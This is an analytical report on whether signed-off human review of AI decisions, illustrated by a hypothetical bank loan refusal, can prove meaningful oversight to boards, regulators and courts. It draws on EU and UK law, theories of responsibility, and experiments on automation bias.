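# Whether Signed-off Human Oversight of AI Decisions Can Be Proved to Boards, Regulators and Courts

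## What a sign-off is and what it is asked to prove

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person examines a computer system's output and has the power to change or stop it. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies rely on it where artificial intelligence (AI) scores, ranks or recommends things about people, and laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom attach consequences to whether it happened. The usual evidence is a sign-off, a recorded act such as a signature, click or approval by which a named person accepts an AI output or the decision based on it. A sign-off takes almost no effort to collect, and organisations point to it when asked who was responsible.

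In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI system, bought from a software company, to assess applications for personal loans. The system gives one applicant a low score and recommends refusal. Nine seconds after the recommendation appears on a credit officer's screen, she clicks "approve", which accepts the recommendation and denies him the loan. The bank's log records her user name, the score, and the times when the recommendation appeared and when she clicked. The applicant asks whether anybody read his application. Some months later the bank's board asks much the same about the whole lending operation, followed by a regulator and eventually a court. The bank offers all four the logged click as evidence that a person made the decision.

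### Four claims inside one click

"A person reviewed it" can mean any of the following:

1. This person signed.
2. This person examined this case.
3. This person had the information, competence, authority, time and independence to reach another result.
4. Reviews of this kind catch errors at a known rate.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and evidence for one does not prove the next. The bank's log is decent evidence that the officer signed, but a colleague may have used her login. Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector risk practitioner, recounts a worse example in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real court transcriber who had never certified them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and then alerted the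 transcriber.

Even if the officer did click, she may not have opened the file. Nine seconds is suspicious but not conclusive, because she could have read the application on another screen beforehand, or the man could have failed a plain requirement that takes a moment to check. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a very similar case in recruitment. A hiring manager's screen marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice looks at the green candidates and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked on each. Most of the employers it dealt with had believed that their tools only supported decisions.

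If the officer has twenty minutes and reads everything, she has examined the case. But her screen shows the score without the reasons for it, and bank policy does not allow someone of her grade to lend below a certain score, so she could not have reached another result however hard she looked.

Even if a bank officer has the reasons, the grade and a free afternoon, she may still approve wrong refusals because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. The bank cannot know whether its officers catch nine wrong refusals in ten, or one in ten, unless it measures this.

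Proving the last claim does not prove the others either. A catch rate describes many reviews, so if the bank's officers spotted 80% of planted errors in a test, that would be good news about the process but would not show whether this officer opened this man's file. A bank that wants to satisfy everyone who is asking needs separate evidence at each level.

### What a capable reviewer needs

The five conditions in the third claim are scattered across guidance and statutes whose lists differ. The fullest discussion is *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS states that it offers no legal interpretation there. It starts from four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency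 to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is actually trying to reduce the risk. It then adds expertise, sufficient time and freedom from fear of the consequences.

For the credit officer, **information** means at least the application, the main reasons for the score and some idea of how reliable it is. **Competence** means knowing about lending and how this particular system goes wrong. The EDPS cites mortgage credit scoring as work that may be possible to oversee only with expertise in the field.

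**Authority** is the easiest condition to meet on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to override it. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and heavy workloads and limited training made overrides even less likely. The advisers also lacked **time**. Whether a reviewer has enough time depends on the case and on how many others are waiting. Nine seconds may be enough to deal with a missing document, but will not be enough to assess a self-employed applicant with irregular income.

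**Independence** requires that reviewers can disagree with the machine safely and that they form their own view of the case. In 2019 the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for an override, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the need for reviewers to form their own view in September 2026, writing that "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have real permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement within the time available.

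The EDPS reports on experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit lending. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests. This complicates oversight for lenders, since a loan officer can be free of the machine's influence and still refuse a loan because she thinks the bank would want her to.

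Statutes cover less of this than the guidance does. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms from the consolidated text that the Act's amendment in the summer of 2026 left this wording unchanged. The wording does not mention time or independence. "Support" could be read to include them, but a bank could also read the sentence narrowly and give well-trained officers with the right job titles only nine seconds per case.

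### What a signature does in law

Lawyers have thought about signatures for much longer than about oversight. Mason's *The Signature in Law* (2022) lists many functions of a signature, from proving that a document is complete to letting governments tax it. Three matter here: identifying the signer, binding the signer, and attesting to a fact.

Electronic signatures are best at proving who signed. The EU's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, defines an electronic signature broadly, as electronic data that a person attaches to or associates with other data and uses to sign. Under Article 25, a court may not refuse such a signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. A "qualified" signature, which needs a certified device and certificate, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The Law Commission, which reviews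 the law of England and Wales, has pointed out that English courts have accepted even a click on an "I accept" box. The officer's click on "approve" can therefore count as a signature. Using a qualified signature with a certified time stamp would give the bank excellent proof of who clicked and when, but no further proof that the officer read anything.

When people call a signature serious, they usually mean that it binds the signer. Mason sets out the facts of the famous English case, *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). Miss L'Estrange, who ran a café, signed a sales form agreeing to buy a cigarette machine. The form excluded, in very small print, any warranty it did not state. The machine failed to work. She won in the county court but lost on appeal because she had signed. Lord Justice Scrutton, quoted in a later judgment on the legal database Trans-Lex, said that "it is wholly immaterial whether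 he has read the document or not".

The rule has exceptions for fraud and misrepresentation. In that later case, a shop assistant told a customer that the form she was signing excluded liability only for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins. The form excluded liability for all damage, and the judge found that the assistant had innocently misrepresented it. Otherwise, a signature is binding, online as well as on paper. According to *eIDAS and E-Signature*, a guide hosted by a software vendor, the EU's Court of Justice held a buyer to terms he had clicked on but never read, because he could have read them.

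Contract law binds people to what they sign, whether or not they read it, so that the other side can rely on the document without investigating what the signer read or understood. Because the signature is binding either way, it cannot also be evidence that the signer read the document. A reviewer who signs off on an AI decision may stand behind it, but her signature alone does not prove that she read what she signed.

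Of the three functions, only attestation bears on whether a review took place. According to Mason, one function of a signature is to show that a person "acknowledges, verifies or witnesses" the content of a document without agreeing to be bound by it. A witness to a will signs in this way. So would the credit officer, if the text above her button read "I have read the application and the bank statements, and I agree with the refusal." Unlike the word "approve" alone, that is a statement about a review, and it can be true or false.

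A sign-off is only the signer's word about her own conduct. American bank employees have signed sworn statements without reading them, and the US audit regulator has warned auditors that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review works. Signing electronically may make the problem worse. Mason cites research by the psychologist Eileen Chou suggesting that an electronic signature conveys a weaker sense of the signer's involvement than a handwritten one.

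An attestation also needs to identify exactly which version the person approved. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented case citations in an AI-generated draft and removed them. The uncorrected draft went to the court anyway. Similarly, if the bank's system recalculates scores overnight, the officer may have honestly approved a different recommendation from the one behind the refusal letter.

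### When the review happens, and who runs the system

People can oversee a lending system at three points. Before any decision, a committee at the bank tests the system and sets the cut-off score. During a decision, a loan officer looks at the system's recommendation. Afterwards, someone handles the applicant's complaint or checks a sample of last quarter's refusals. The European Data Protection Supervisor says oversight during operation may matter most, because the reviewer can still step in before the output takes effect.

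This timing matters a good deal in UK law. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local authorities, separates two roles of human review: it helps to determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is a compliance task in its own right. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), "solely automated" means that there was no meaningful human involvement. To be meaningful, a person's part in a decision must be real and able to change the outcome. In practice, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, the reviewer must look at the decision before the organisation applies it to the person. In the ICO's view, designing the tool does not count, because the designers finished long before this applicant applied. A careful complaint handler may correct the refusal afterwards, as the law's safeguards intend,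 but that does not make the original nine-second refusal a human decision.

The AI Act defines two main roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the loan case the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, though a bank that built its own system would be both. Provider and deployer both affect whether the officer can do her job, because the provider largely decides what her screen can show and the bank decides her workload and grade. Article 14 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in part, requires the system to let an overseer understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation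 of AI* (2026) complains that in practice developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often the weaker party.

### What boards, regulators and courts want to know

Directors do not decide individual loans, so they want assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a process works across all the cases they will never see. They care most about the catch rate and the conditions that sustain it. Hopkins would send back any risk assessment that listed "human review" without further detail, and would ask whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions. A single click is almost useless as evidence of this. A year of click records might be useful, but if the typical click took nine seconds, they would count against the bank's claim of effective oversight.

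Regulators expect organisations to demonstrate compliance on request, and failing to do so is itself a problem. The ICO criticised employers partly because they "could not consistently demonstrate" how they had kept managers from relying on the scores. In 2019 it similarly said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. A contributor to the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, finds that companies asked to document oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organisation chart. Such a chart names people who could have reviewed a decision but doesn't show whether anyone did.

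Courts make findings about particular events, such as whether this officer looked at this man's file on that day, and whether he would have got the loan if she had. Two rules govern how a court decides when the evidence is thin. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence runs out. Mason gives the example of a Mrs Brown, who alleged that 329 cheques drawn on her account carried forged signatures. The bank admitted that 100 did and required her to prove the rest. She could not, so she lost on those. Gaps in the bank's records would likewise hurt the loan applicant if he had to prove that nobody reviewed his file, but would hurt the bank if it had to prove that somebody did. The standard of proof is how convinced the court has to be. In most civil cases a fact need only be more likely than not. On that standard, a judge could well conclude from the nine seconds that nobody read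 a forty-page file, unless the bank has better evidence than the click.

The facts the court needs to find also depend on the kind of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the dispute centres on the quality of the review. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless, so the bank or the software company could produce a flawless record of a diligent review and still have to pay.

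## Who is responsible when a person has signed

If the loan refusal turns out to be wrong, the bank may want its officer's click to show that she is responsible, not only that she signed. "Responsible" has several meanings, and her signature settles the question for only some of them.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Tognazzini's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* (2013) uses the example of a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest caused the damage, but whether the host should blame him and whether a court should make him pay are separate questions.

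Four senses of responsibility matter for a sign-off. The credit officer can hold the role of reviewing refusals. She can be accountable, meaning that others may fairly ask her why she approved. She can deserve blame, and she can owe compensation.

A signature is good evidence that the signer took on the case as its reviewer, and it makes her the obvious person to ask about it. It does not show that she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew and could have done. It also does not show who has to pay for any harm. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the cause. For example, employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit.

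The person who signed may also have to account for a decision they cannot explain. A reviewer who clicked because the score was low can honestly say so, but that does not explain why the bank refused the loan. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four "responsibility gaps" around automated systems: a culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed; two accountability gaps, moral and public, where nobody can explain the decision; and an active responsibility gap, where nobody is in a position to prevent harm. A signature can hide all four because the record always names someone.

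### From approval to blame

The usual argument for holding the reviewer responsible has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever approves a decision makes it their own.
2. The reviewer approved this decision.
3. So the reviewer is responsible for it.

Premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because a record of approval can leave out a lot. *Who Approved This?* (2026) is a case study of a financial technology startup where engineers review software changes written by AI agents. One engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fixed a misleading figure, but the platform recorded both as ordinary approvals. It also kept no record that the engineer had an AI agent read the code first and then checked the agent's findings.

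Premise 1 is the weaker one, because "makes it their own" is ambiguous. If it means the reviewer now has to explain the decision, the premise is fair and the argument works. If it means she takes on any blame for the decision, the premise needs a defence, because people normally deserve blame only for what they controlled and understood. Tognazzini traces this idea to Aristotle. We do not hold people responsible for muscle spasms, or for the results of ignorance that was not their fault.

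*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) sets out conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. She must have been a cause of it, and she must have been able, in practice, to choose otherwise (control). She must also not have acted in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (knowledge). To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people expect of one another. Few would dispute that a loan officer must have been able, in practice, to decide differently, though philosophers still argue about whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

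Suppose the bank's system counts an old debt as unpaid and recommends refusing the application. The applicant paid the debt last year, and a bank statement in his file shows the payment. Two officers, Ruth and Dana, might get the case.

Ruth has the full file, half an hour and the authority to lend. She skips the statements and approves the refusal. She could have found the payment and granted the loan, so she deserves some blame, even though the software made the original mistake.

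Dana sees only a score and has eight seconds before the next case is due. She cannot find out about the debt, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing it. But she knows she has not read the file. If the text above her button says she has, she is signing a false statement, and that is her fault. Even without that text, she could perhaps have complained or refused to sign. How much blame she deserves for carrying on depends on what she stood to lose by refusing. In both cases, any blame is for taking part in an empty review, which is usually a lesser fault than wrongly turning this man down.

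If Ruth uses only eight seconds of her half hour, the bank's log might not distinguish her entry from Dana's. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on emergency response, gives the example of an operator blamed for approving a triage category they had no means of checking. It suggests logging what operators could see when they approved, as well as what they decided.

### The moral crumple zone

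After an accident, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even when that person had only limited control over the technology involved. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging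 that set off the accident and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The stall warning made this mistake very hard to correct. The nose was soon so high that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right move seemed wrong. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, even though Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft but not yet on this one.

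Elish's most recent case is the closest to a sign-off, because the person was there only to supervise. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off, as it always was in self-driving mode. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but they later charged the driver with negligent homicide. According to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

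DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that federal investigators found the safety driver to be the main cause of the crash. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* reports that they also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Elish also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that they were blamed out of proportion to the control they had.

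Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so it shows that blame can settle in this way but not how often it does. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, and the blame went to the manufacturer. She suggests that this was partly because the fault came to light slowly and the technicians had no way of seeing it. Wrong loan refusals also come to light slowly, which might protect Dana, although the bank has her name against every one of them.

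A company can also design the crumple zone into its product. Elish mentions that in 2015 Tesla proposed having the driver "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take, and a nurse who gets the blame for not catching the mistake.

### Tracking and tracing

Besides asking whether one person deserves blame, we can ask whether anybody controls the lending system well enough to be responsible for what it does. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They had autonomous weapons in mind, but meant the conditions to apply more widely.

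**Tracking** means that the whole system, people and software together, responds to the human reasons that matter and to the relevant facts. If those had been different, the result would have been different too. A well-known image classifier often told wolves from huskies correctly, but it was tracking snow in the background rather than the animal, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

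At the bank, the main reason for or against lending is whether the applicant can repay. A test for tracking is to change a fact that bears on this, such as whether he has cleared the old debt, and see if the outcome changes. It will change if Ruth reads the statements, but if Dana has the case, it will change only if the software takes them into account.

However, tracking does not require the reviewer herself to respond to the right reasons. If the bank's credit committee has written a sensible policy and the software follows it well, the system may track those reasons even if Dana adds nothing. That would be good for applicants, but awkward for a bank that offers Dana's signature as its proof of human control.

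**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose engineers at the software company know the score is unreliable for self-employed people, but consider lending decisions the bank's responsibility. Dana knows that applicants will blame her, but doesn't know how the score works. If nobody else at either company understands both, the system fails the tracing condition, even though every refusal has a signature. Ruth could meet the condition if the bank had taught her how the system goes wrong.

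*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the tracing condition to an AI agent that services loans and freezes some customers' accounts. A reviewer approves three hundred of the agent's proposals a day. The book concludes that this reviewer does not meet the condition, and that anyone who relies on such a person has "designed for blame rather than for control".

### What the reviewer is there to do

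Organisations often put a person into an automated process without saying what the person is supposed to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine possible roles in *Humans in the Loop*, and add that one person can fill several at once. The right-hand column of the table applies their list to the bank.

| Role | What the person is for | Evidence the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, allowing for unusual circumstances, countering bias | Tests with known errors; overrides with reasons specific to the case |
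| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | Drills in which staff switched it off and assessed loans by hand |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | Reasons written at the time that match the real basis for it |
| Dignitary | Treating the applicant as a person rather than as data | Records of contact with him and of what he was able to say |
| Accountability | Bearing liability or censure | Proof that she had the power, information and time to decide |
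| Stand-in | Showing that the bank has done something | The signature |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | Time stamps |
| "Warm body" | Preserving a human job | The payroll |
| Interface | Linking the system to the people who deal with it | Records of her conversations with applicants |

A signature by itself proves only the stand-in role, which Crootof and colleagues suspect many humans in the loop currently play. This is a problem when an organisation claims one role and offers evidence of another. If the bank says that its officers correct errors and offers a year of time-stamped clicks as evidence, it has shown only that they slow the software down a little.

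Human review left many errors uncorrected in Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the system's fully automated fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44% of the findings a person had reviewed. That is a big improvement, but nobody would guess from a reviewer's signature that the accusation had a 44% chance of being false.

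In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for claiming more than the evidence supports. By analogy with greenwashing, it means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to put a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They trace "human in the loop" to robotics, where sensors send information to a controller and instructions go back to the machine. A loan decision has no such return path, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. They also think the law gives organisations an incentive to exaggerate human involvement, since some protections apply only when a decision is fully automated.

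Their paper is a short argument about language. It does not measure how common humanwashing is or accuse any particular company of it. A bank could mislead people just as well by saying "our staff review every application". The advice at the end is more useful. When somebody mentions a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues would ask what effect that person is supposed to have on the decision and whether there is any evidence of it.

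### Why a name is still worth having

There are still good reasons to want a named person on a decision. One is that reviewers can refuse, and some do. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, an engineer found that a test had passed the automated checks by luck and failed three times out of five on a local machine. The team fixed it before the change went in. That engineer, however, could check the result by running the test. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for AI applications, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output, and notes that oversight in practice depends on the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. The Polish employment advisers had the formal right to override but lacked their institution's backing.

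Professionals also accept responsibility when they take a job. Crootof and colleagues describe medical software that only gives a physician information to consider. In its makers' view, the physician keeps authority over the final decision and moral and legal responsibility for it. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for what happens later, even if by then he has no good options. By the same reasoning, Dana should have asked in her first week whether she would ever see a file.

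This argument is fairly convincing for a senior physician, who can insist on better conditions or leave, but much less so for a junior officer who needs the salary. Accepting a role also does not make it possible to perform. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a role should be clearly described, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. At a minimum, Dana's role is not achievable with the support available.

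Finally, a name gives the applicant somebody to question, which is valuable even if Dana is not to blame. If she says she had only a score and eight seconds, that is a poor reason for refusing a loan, but he learns a lot about the bank and can ask who set the time limit. She can help him more if she can get answers from others. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, and worries that confident-looking scores will discourage reviewers from asking colleagues for advice.

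### From the software company to the officer's desk

Answering the applicant's next question means looking beyond Dana. The software cannot be responsible because, as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* points out, it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Responsibility must lie with people and organisations, and the loan case has four candidates.

**The provider**, the software company, controls what data the model learns from, which errors the company tests for, what the officer's screen can show and what the instructions warn about. It holds the design documents, test results, list of known faults and version history. A reviewer can hardly watch for a weakness the provider has concealed. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Crootof and colleagues recount that investigators later found the company had knowingly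 misled the US aviation regulator about its automated flight-control system, so the pilots' training materials contained too little information about it.

**The deployer**, in this case the bank, decides whether to buy the system, which loans to use it for, where to set the cut-off score and who may override it. It holds the contract, the lending policy and all the logs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that would support a claim of human approval, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and what they can see. Nearly all of this evidence would be on the bank's servers.

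Deployers are well placed to shift blame to the people below them. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The helmsmen had lost track of which station was steering because the on-screen notice was in tiny type. According to Crootof and colleagues, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

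*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the bank cannot transfer its responsibility to a reviewer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and India's equivalent, the organisation remains accountable for the use of personal data, and human oversight is only one of the controls it must operate. The book presents this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work.

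**The manager** who sets the quota controls how long an officer can spend on each file. In a seven-hour day, an officer who spends half an hour on each file gets through fourteen. If her manager expects three hundred, she has 84 seconds for each, without a break. If he also tells her to read every file properly, she cannot follow both instructions, and if she then misses something, much of the responsibility is his for setting the target. He holds the targets, the staffing requests, the performance reviews and any complaints from the team. He may be working to a budget set by senior managers, who have duties of their own.

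**The reviewer** has the least control and the least evidence. She can decide how to use the time she has, whether to click and whether to protest. Her evidence may be only her memory and a few notes. Her employer holds the records that would show she had eight seconds and only a score to go on, and it may prefer to emphasize her signature. If Dana ever emailed her manager to say that she could not read the files in the time allowed, she should keep a copy of the email.

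## Whether reviewers catch AI errors

Ruth could have caught the bank's mistake, although Dana could not. Oversight laws are based on the assumption that somebody in Ruth's position will usually notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption many times and found that reviewers notice errors less often than it implies, but more often than some critics suggest.

### The case against oversight policies

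Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes.
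2. People cannot reliably catch the mistakes.
3. So the policies make flawed algorithms look safe, and help agencies and vendors push the blame onto front-line staff.

Green thinks all three kinds of oversight policy fail. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people use it well. He cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants the tool recommended releasing. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight.

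The argument depends on the second premise, that reviewers don't reliably catch errors, and "reliably" is ambiguous. If the premise means that reviewers miss more than a few errors, it is almost certainly true. If it means that decisions are no better with a reviewer than without one, the evidence is mixed. Green himself mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children. But much of his conclusion doesn't need the stronger claim. A policy can create a false sense of security even if reviewers catch half the errors, so long as everyone assumes they catch nearly all.

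### What reviewers catch in experiments

In one laboratory study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 MRI scans for torn knee ligaments. Each clinician read every scan twice, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis and confidence level. The two rounds were in random order and at least two weeks apart. With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted readings. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), the clinician had been right when working alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed all 132 to automation bias, although a few may be ordinary inconsistency, since people sometimes give different answers when they read the same scan twice.

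The 45.5% is a large share of a small number. With the AI's help, clinicians corrected 833 readings they had got wrong alone, over six times as many as they changed from right to wrong. By the study's figures, the AI was right about 91% of the time, and the clinicians and the AI together did better than either did separately.

The cases where the AI was wrong matter more for a sign-off. The published figures imply that the clinicians still reached the right answer in about two-thirds of them, so their review was a real safeguard but let about a third of the errors through. Specialists in sports medicine were misled least often. On average, each abandoned a right answer because of the AI 1.6 times, compared with 4.5 times for orthopaedic doctors from outside the field. The specialists took less than nine seconds per scan, though they had only one narrow question to answer about each.

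The researchers later interviewed twenty of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. If the bank's officers are like these clinicians, they could attest in good faith, but wrongly, that the score never swayed them.

Doctors did worse when they had to check prose. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. The percentages are rough because the study had only 20 doctors and four faulty drafts, but they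 suggest that doctors often miss errors in AI-drafted replies.

Recruitment experiments test for bias rather than mistakes of fact. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs using simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified men of different races. Participants who worked alone or with a neutral AI picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates (University of Washington, 2025). When the AI was racially biased, participants picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time (*BiasLab*, 2026).

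*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to our bank's situation, run by the Joint Research Centre. The researchers first recruited members of the public as "applicants". In the lending version, each applicant received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to give back. They trained AI models to predict who would repay well. They then asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and paid them according to how an applicant they chose had performed.

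Some of the professionals worked alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those professionals still followed its advice as closely as others followed the fair AI's. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

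Yet even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The reviewers were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice, so a bank would be wrong to cite their frequent overrides as proof of effective oversight.

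Some of this research can fairly be criticised for testing people who had no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for online tasks, and gave them jobs such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something like their real work found much weaker bias or none. Professional knowledge evidently helps, but it does not solve the problem, because the doctors who sent faulty replies were also experts doing something very like their usual work.

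*Man and machine* (2026) reviews evidence from real courts on judges who receive risk scores. The first reasonably large randomised trial in the field, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on outcomes, and another study found that the influence of automated recommendations fell over time. These findings should ease the fear that judges will simply follow the scores, but they do not show that judges catch errors, because a judge who ignores every score is not identifying the wrong ones.

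### Why errors get through

One reason reviewers miss AI errors is anchoring, in which a number or suggestion influences a later judgement. It can affect even people who have already made up their minds. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment in which researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's outputs to make them wrong but plausible. Radiologists who had read the scan first then abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 such cases.

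People also avoid effort, and disagreeing with a machine usually takes more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. At the bank, accepting the AI's decision takes one click. Overriding a refusal may take a form, a written reason and an awkward conversation with the manager, and if the applicant later defaults, everybody will know who approved the loan.

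A large volume of decisions also makes review harder. Thomas Dratsch, who led a study of automation bias in mammography, thinks radiologists who read screening mammograms may be especially susceptible to it because the work is so repetitive (Health Imaging, *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

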